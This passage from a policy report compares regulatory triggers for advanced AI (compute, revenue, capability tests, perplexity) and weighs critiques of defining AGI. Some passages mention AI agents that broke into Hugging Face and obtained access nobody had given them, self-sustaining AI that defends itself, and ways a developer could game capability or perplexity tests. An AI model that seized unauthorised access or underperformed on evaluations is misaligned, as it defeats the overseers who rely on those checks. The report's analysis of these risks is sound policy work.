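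California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later training as well as the original run.

#### A worked estimate

Suppose that the model inside Ledger, the hypothetical office-work system, has 400 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens of text. At six operations per parameter per token, training took:

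6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is well above the European threshold and well below California's. Now suppose Ledger's maker continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Producing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. If the model produces 20 trillion tokens in this stage, the extra computation is:

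8 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The total is then 10²⁶, exactly California's threshold, and one more day of training would put the model over it. A regulator would need the company's records of both stages to tell whether the model had crossed the threshold, because the original run alone understates the total.

The model's design matters too, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If Ledger used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the original run would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the European threshold, though its clients might hardly notice the difference.

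#### Too high and too low at once

A great advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can work out before training whether it will apply. But its relation to risk weakens over time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Dangerous abilities could then appear in models below the threshold, while cheaper chips will let more companies train unremarkable models above it. Raising the threshold would exclude the unremarkable models but also more of the dangerous ones.

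Developers can also improve a model in ways that add little to its training compute. They can train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model reason for longer each time someone uses it. Training thresholds don't count this extra reasoning.

### Revenue

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to large developers of frontier AI. Its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. California uses the same revenue figure to decide which frontier developers face its most extensive duties.

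The revenue test is meant to spare universities and small companies paperwork they could not easily afford. Revenue is almost useless for judging how dangerous a model is, but it is easy to check because companies already keep accounts. The test is also hard to evade, since few firms would give up $100 million in sales to avoid publishing a safety framework.

A revenue threshold can miss a company with a powerful model and few customers. If Ledger's dozen clients pay a total of $200 million a year, its maker falls below New York's threshold however much computation it used. Such a case is plausible, since Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without a product on sale. A developer that kept its best system for its own research could also fall below the threshold, and Sarma and colleagues expect AGI to appear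 first in that kind of internal use.

### Capability thresholds

A law can also name an ability directly, as the Sanders and Casar bill does with its precursor traits. California's SB 53 leaves most of the definition to large developers, who must explain how they set and assess their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies know their models best, so their thresholds may be technically sound. But two developers can choose different thresholds, and the one with the higher threshold will reach it later.

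If a legislature wanted to set the threshold itself, it would have to specify a test. Suppose a rule requires government review of any model that succeeds in at least half of its attempts to break into a standard simulated network. A developer runs the test ten times on a model whose true success rate is 55%. The model should be reviewed, but there is about a 26% chance that it will succeed fewer than five times and avoid review. If the developer can run the whole set of ten attempts three times and report only the lowest result, that chance rises to about 60%. The rule therefore has to fix the number of attempts and require the developer to report all of them.

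A better test setup can also raise a model's score, so a company that wanted to stay below a threshold would have no reason to spend weeks improving the setup. Independent testers would have a reason to, but their work is slow and expensive.

### Perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it.

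To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability that it assigned to each token before seeing it. For *n* tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gave three tokens probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, the product of those probabilities is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. Better predictions give lower perplexity.

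Perplexity is attractive because it is cheap to measure, it has no pass mark beyond which it stops distinguishing between models, and developers can predict fairly well how it will fall as they use more data and computation. A regulator could set a limit in advance and check it in an afternoon.

Most of the technical difficulties have solutions. For example, models divide text into tokens differently, so their perplexities are not directly comparable. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, while another splits it into 200 and has a perplexity of 5. The second model has the worse (higher) perplexity, but it assigned the whole passage a higher probability. Testers can correct for this by measuring uncertainty per character.

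Perplexity seems less able to show how far a system exceeds people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than humans at predicting the next token. By this measure, AI passed human level years ago, when it was still bad at most jobs. Any useful perplexity limit would therefore have to be based on other evidence about which perplexities go with which abilities.

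#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures for the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

His first and last objections are closely connected. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit would therefore have a strong incentive to keep improving its model this way, and could do so without crossing the limit.

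A company trying to stay within a limit can easily game the test because its aim is to make its model look worse. It could, for example, adjust the model to give its most likely next word a probability of 60% instead of 90%. The model's perplexity on most text would rise, but its answers would be exactly the same if it always chose the most likely word. A careful tester could detect and undo this trick, but the company would know the model better and could try others.

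These objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only trigger. It could still be useful alongside other measurements, particularly for a model that has not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

### Comparing the triggers

| Trigger | Clarity | Cost of checking | Resistance to gaming | Fit to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, defined in words | Low | High, with no agreed test | Low | Good in principle |
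| Precursor traits without a set test | Low | High | Moderate | Good for early warning, but catches current models |
| Ability measured by a set test | High | High | Moderate if outsiders run it | Best |
| Training computation | High | Low | Moderate | Rough, and worse each year |
| Company revenue | High | Very low | High | Poor |
| Perplexity | High once everyone uses the same text | Low | Low | Partial |

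Because the triggers that best match the risk are expensive to check and the cheap ones match it poorly, it makes sense to use them in stages. A regulator can use computation to decide which models to examine, then use a capability test to decide what their developers must do. If a proper test costs $2 million, testing 1,000 models would cost $2 billion, but testing only the 20 that took the most computation would cost $40 million. Hawley's bill roughly follows this plan.

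The first stage will miss some dangerous models, so the regulator also needs the power to scrutinize models below the threshold. The European Commission has that power. Revenue is a better basis for deciding how much paperwork a company can handle than for deciding whether anyone should test its model.

Timing is harder to fix. A compute threshold can apply before training begins, but a capability test can't be run until a model exists, and by then the developer may already be using it to build the next one. To test earlier, testers would have to examine models during training, so companies would have to give them access much sooner than most do now.

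## Should governments define AGI at all?

A government that uses the term AGI should define it, but most decisions are easier to make without the term. Some researchers want an exact definition and a score, while participants in a 2025 forum on national security preferred a set of warning signs. Several critics would drop the term because they think it mainly helps the companies that promote it. Others are more concerned about who writes the definition, because governments that adopt it may end up pursuing someone else's goals.

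### Define AGI and measure it

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people cannot usefully discuss how far away AGI is until they agree on what it is. They call the term "a constantly moving goalpost" because each time AI masters something that seemed to need human intelligence, people change the criteria. If advisers tell a minister in 2025 that AGI is five years away, and in 2027 that it is still five years away, she cannot tell without a fixed definition whether progress has been slow or the advisers have changed what they mean by AGI.

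Hendrycks and colleagues also think a full examination guards against the common mistake of expecting AGI too soon. People who see only a system's finished work may make this mistake because they don't notice the workarounds that hide its weaknesses. The researchers compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest part, and want testers to find the weakest part of an AI system.

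A fixed definition also lets people check forecasts, but it is only useful for planning if someone keeps applying it to new models. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues judged a score of 100% on their definition unlikely within a year, because developers still had to solve problems such as invented facts and continual learning. They were probably right, but no score has been published for any 2026 model, so nobody can say how far short of 100% the latest models fall.

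The best argument against defining AGI is that a precise definition does not make people agree on the goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) considers whether better definitions could rescue the term. The paper cannot rule this out but gives three reasons for doubt. First, people often like AGI as a goal because it promises a single vision for the whole field, whereas the paper argues that the field should have many goals. Second, it argues that "intelligence" and "general" have associations that no careful definition can remove. A voter who hears that a machine scored 95% on an AGI test will probably not picture test tasks such as card-sorting games. Third, it argues that people who pursue AGI often concentrate on the technology and lose sight of what it should do for human beings.

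Even Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the ten-domain definition, has doubts about AGI as a milestone. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports his view that AGI may not be the next big breakthrough, because AI's abilities are so uneven. He wants careful scientific evaluation of what AI systems can do and what risks they pose.

These objections are stronger against the term "AGI" than against the measurements. A government could publish the same ten results every year as a "profile of AI abilities", without a total score, and its planners would lose very little.

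### Replace it with signposts

Hendrycks and colleagues also list types of AI that could matter to governments before AGI arrives. "Pandemic AI" could design and produce a new pathogen, "Cyberwarfare AI" could attack a power grid, and "Self-Sustaining AI" could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself. A security ministry could watch for these without asking whether any of them was AGI.

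Participants in a forum at the US Capitol on 18 September 2025 reached a similar conclusion. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, organised it with the Future of Life Institute, which helped pay for it. About 80 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants saw confusion over AGI as an obstacle to policy. They also thought existing benchmarks, such as scores on the law school entrance exam, were a poor guide to strategic risk.

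The Federation proposed that agencies watch for three abilities instead:

- automating a significant part of research and development
- working autonomously for long periods
- contributing meaningfully to military or strategic decisions

The speakers described AGI in different ways, which shows why it helps to avoid a single definition. One described it as the equivalent of millions of programmers, limited only by the supply of computing power. Another spoke of "deception machines" that would leave governments in a permanent fog of war, and a third described a system that could "automate the process of automation". An economics ministry, an intelligence agency and a science ministry might each prefer a different description, but they can use signposts to track all three without choosing one.

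Participants also favoured what they called "no-regrets" actions, which would be useful no matter when AGI arrived. These included wargames, trusted channels for companies to report incidents, and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

The main weakness of the three signposts is that they have no numbers. "Significant" and "long" are as open to argument as "most" in Senator Rounds's definition of AGI. A background paper by Oliver Stephenson for the forum was more specific, putting the best systems' time horizon on software tasks at just over two hours and doubling every seven months. At that rate, systems could complete month-long tasks by 2030.

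At that rate, the horizon would have reached a little over eight hours by November 2026. METR's latest figure was up to 27 hours, on a different and harder set of tasks. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a working month of about 167 hours in:

3.6 × log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 9.5 months

That would be around September 2027. The trend may not last, and the two sets of tasks are not strictly comparable. But an official whose plan said "month-long tasks by 2030" would know it needed revising, while one whose plan said "long periods" might not notice.

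#### Does a list miss the risks of generality?

A list of signposts covers only dangers that somebody thought of in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warns that AI will gain abilities nobody was considering, and that anyone who assumes it will do only the things on a list "is reasoning from a bad premise". Codebreaking, for example, was not one of the forum's three signposts, but by early December, when he was writing, US security agencies and eight large technology companies had called for a rapid switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

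A general system can also combine abilities that testers checked one at a time. Ledger, the hypothetical office-work system, writes persuasive letters, understands company accounts and can fill in a bank's online forms. Each ability is ordinary office work, but together they would make the system highly capable of fraud. Ten abilities can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so no institute could test every combination of a long list of abilities. The Federation's own report attributes the danger of losing control to growing capability, generality and autonomy together.

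This objection seems right, but it does not justify going back to an AGI threshold. Surprising combinations become more likely as a system becomes more general, and there is no reason to expect a sudden change when it matches a well-educated adult. Governments need a measure of breadth to go with the list. A test institute could, for example, reserve a fifth of its time for tasks not on the list, drawing some at random from an official catalogue of occupations and letting skilled testers improvise the rest. If a new model did much better on these tasks than the last one, officials would know their list was probably out of date, even if nobody could yet say what to add.

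### Drop the term

In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that AGI is a vague label that helps technology executives raise private and public money while avoiding accountability. They think the label makes a program that predicts words look like a solution to social problems. They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said people should not worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change.

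They also call AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". If abundance is coming, present-day problems seem less urgent. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for instance, has suggested "universal basic compute", in which everyone would own a small share of access to AGI. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI also helped to motivate Stargate, a huge data-centre project that President Trump announced in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the US House passed. (The Senate later removed the ban.)

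Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write mainly about research. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and they say talk of AGI makes these traps worse. Eryk Salvaggio, a coauthor, has applied the traps to policymakers, and the table gives his examples.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals | A journalist and a former White House adviser used at least five meanings of AGI in one conversation |
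| Supercharging bad science | Almost any result looks like progress toward a vague goal | Claims that AI gets "10x better every six to nine months" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Political choices look technical | Visions of a superhuman decision-maker at the centre of society |
| Goal lottery | Money or luck picks the goal | Research that relies on consumer data because it is easy to get |
| Generality debt | Hopes for a general tool postpone hard decisions | Using more energy now in the hope that AGI will fix the climate |
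| Normalized exclusion | The people affected have no say | Little input from labour unions |

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field pursue more specific and more varied goals, and that a broader group of people choose them. If it must have one overarching goal, they suggest benefiting human beings. That is a weak substitute for AGI as a goal, because people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they disagree about AGI.

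Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have written a book criticising AI hype, make a more practical objection. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that an announcement of AGI would give a government nothing to act on. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable milestone in the first nuclear explosion, and the bomb changed the world at once. They expect AGI to have neither property, because they think no particular level of ability marks a clear threshold and businesses will take decades to make full use of the technology. They still consider AI important. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too.

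They also distinguish capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, from power, which is how much it can change the world. Power depends on what people allow the system to do. An AI could know more than any medical researcher and still be unable to replace one, because society would not let it run large experiments on people. A laboratory test of capability therefore cannot show whether a system "outperforms humans" at a real job.

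Critics of the term "AGI" do not agree on what to say instead. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on AI in education, Watters (2026) also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's label, "normal technology".

#### What the AI of 2026 changes

This case is now weakest in its description of what AI can do. In 2025 Hanna and Bender described chatbots as proficient "at one thing", predicting words, and treated autonomous science as an inflated industry promise. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof was not autonomous science, because Alpöge took part, but a system that can do this is clearly good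 at more than one thing.

Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations have held up better. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), written with people on both sides of that debate, predicted that existing benchmarks would probably saturate by 2028. It also predicted that until at least 2029, AI would still fail at some routine tasks and be unsuitable for work that needs very high reliability. Several benchmarks saturated well before 2028, but Epoch AI's tests of AI on its own work suggest that the prediction about reliability still holds.

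The claim that people can keep AI as a tool at any level of capability by limiting its power now looks doubtful. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 obtained access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better containment would have stopped the agents, and it might have. But how much containment a system needs depends on what it can do, so officials still have to measure its capability. Slow adoption is also less reassuring for some dangers than for others. Although AI may take decades to transform hospitals, a single attacker with a capable model could already shut one down.

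Narayanan and Kapoor have always allowed for one major exception to their "normal technology" view, which is AI that repeatedly improves itself. In 2025 they wanted early warning of such AI, and pointed out that AGI might arrive long before or long after it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, says that the "normal technology" view is correct unless something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He still doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI "transformative" and announce a new research organisation that will study how institutions can adapt. They want more evidence on self-improvement and on how quickly people adopt AI. They would drop AGI but keep self-improvement as a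 signpost, which is close to the position of the forum at the Capitol.

A forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, questions whether the future Narayanan expects is normal. In an interview, he described AI that company heads could consult on most of their big decisions. The post argues that such a system would have to think roughly as generally as a person, which would make it AGI or very nearly so. That may be right, but it does not make the label more useful. A court deciding who is liable when a chief executive follows bad advice from such a system would face the same question whether or not anyone called the system AGI.

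Much of the case against the term does not depend on what AI can do. Executives gain from announcing AGI whether or not they are right, and Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, did so in September 2026 without defining it. If AI were ten times better, people would still use the word in several senses, and leaving workers out of the discussion would matter more. The argument about postponed decisions depends partly on AI's abilities. A promise of AGI is still a poor reason to put off climate policy, but expecting some help from AI becomes more reasonable as it gets better at science.

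Without its own definition of AGI, a government will also have trouble saying whether it agrees when a company announces that it has built AGI. The government can remove the term from its own documents, but it cannot stop companies, investors and journalists from using it.

### Ask who writes the definition

Aguilera Briones argues that most countries are "definition-takers", which regulate and buy AI using standards written by others, mostly a few companies, governments and benchmark designers. The 19 countries in the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of its AI investment, so they have little influence over those companies.

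Adopting a foreign standard can change what a country does. Research on public rankings has found that ranked organisations reorganise themselves to score better, and Aguilera Briones expects a country that accepts an outside index of AI readiness to begin "to govern toward the index". Suppose such an index gives 30% of its marks for computing power and none for work in local languages. A ministry with $50 million could move the country up eight places by building a small data centre, while spending the money on medical translation in rural clinics would not improve its rank. Because the minister has to explain the ranking to parliament, the ministry might choose the data centre even if the clinics need the money more.

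The same thing could happen with definitions of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their test examples are in English and not culturally neutral. If Ethiopia adopted their score, it could record rapid progress toward AGI while machine translation kept making dangerous mistakes in Tigrinya. Fletcher and Khan call AI companies' definitions "political instruments" because they influence what people measure and which problems a company can put off. OpenAI's charter, for instance, focuses on "economically valuable work", which could leave out much of the work people do in a country where many grow their own food or care for relatives without pay.

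Aguilera Briones proposes checking five things about any definition:

- who wrote it
- who gains from the verdict
- who certifies that a system meets it
- whether outsiders can check the result or appeal
- who can change the definition

These checks are just as useful for domestic definitions. Under Representative Harrigan's amendment, the Pentagon would write, apply and revise its own tiers of AGI, and outsiders might never see them. Aguilera Briones warns that moving control of the definition from a foreign laboratory to an unaccountable ministry would not make it any easier to challenge.

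The best counterargument is that shared definitions are a public good. If 50 countries each wrote their own, developers would face 50 tests and nobody could compare the results. Small countries also save money by using a standard that somebody else maintains. Aguilera Briones accepts this and objects only to countries adopting a standard they cannot question. A country could use a foreign definition but employ analysts who can show where it fits badly, and it could refuse later changes. It could also join the bodies that write the standards.

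That is sensible, but a country that cannot find experts to test AI models will struggle to find experts to challenge the tests. Neighbouring countries could share a small team. The proposal also needs testing. Aguilera Briones says that nobody else has yet applied the framework, and discloses a professional interest in governments adopting it.

### Disagreements about facts and about purpose

Some of these disputes are about facts, so evidence could settle or at least narrow them. Others are about what governments should want, which can't be determined by testing AI systems.

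| Question | Kind | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How much can AI speed up AI research? | Fact | Companies' records of how fast their research advances |
| Can a new ability do great harm before most businesses adopt it? | Fact | Incident reports and tests of specific dangers |
| Do separate tests predict what a system can do with its abilities combined? | Fact | Results on tasks outside the list |
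| Do foreign indices change national spending? | Fact | Budgets before and after a country joins an index |
| Should public research aim for machines that match people? | Purpose | Political debate |
| Whose work and which languages should count? | Purpose | Consultation with the people affected |
| Who should be able to change the definition? | Purpose | Law and negotiation |

Officials who argue about the definition of AGI may really disagree about how fast AI will improve and spread. Stephenson points out in a background paper that an official who thinks AGI is imminent may want policies like those for nuclear weapons, while one who expects AI to spread like electricity may care more about regulating industries and retraining workers.

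Other disputes arise because people want a definition for different purposes. Aguilera Briones distinguishes four: settling whether a system qualifies, giving people a common vocabulary, supporting forecasts and triggering early precautions. A definition can suit one purpose but not another. A rough warning sign that suits a security agency, for example, would be no use to a criminal court.

The hardest disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts and on what a definition of AGI is for. Two ministers could accept every published result about the latest model and still disagree about whether to spend public money on giving AI a lasting memory or on translation for rural clinics. With a better definition, they could tell which project brings AGI closer, but they would still have to decide which one their country needs more.
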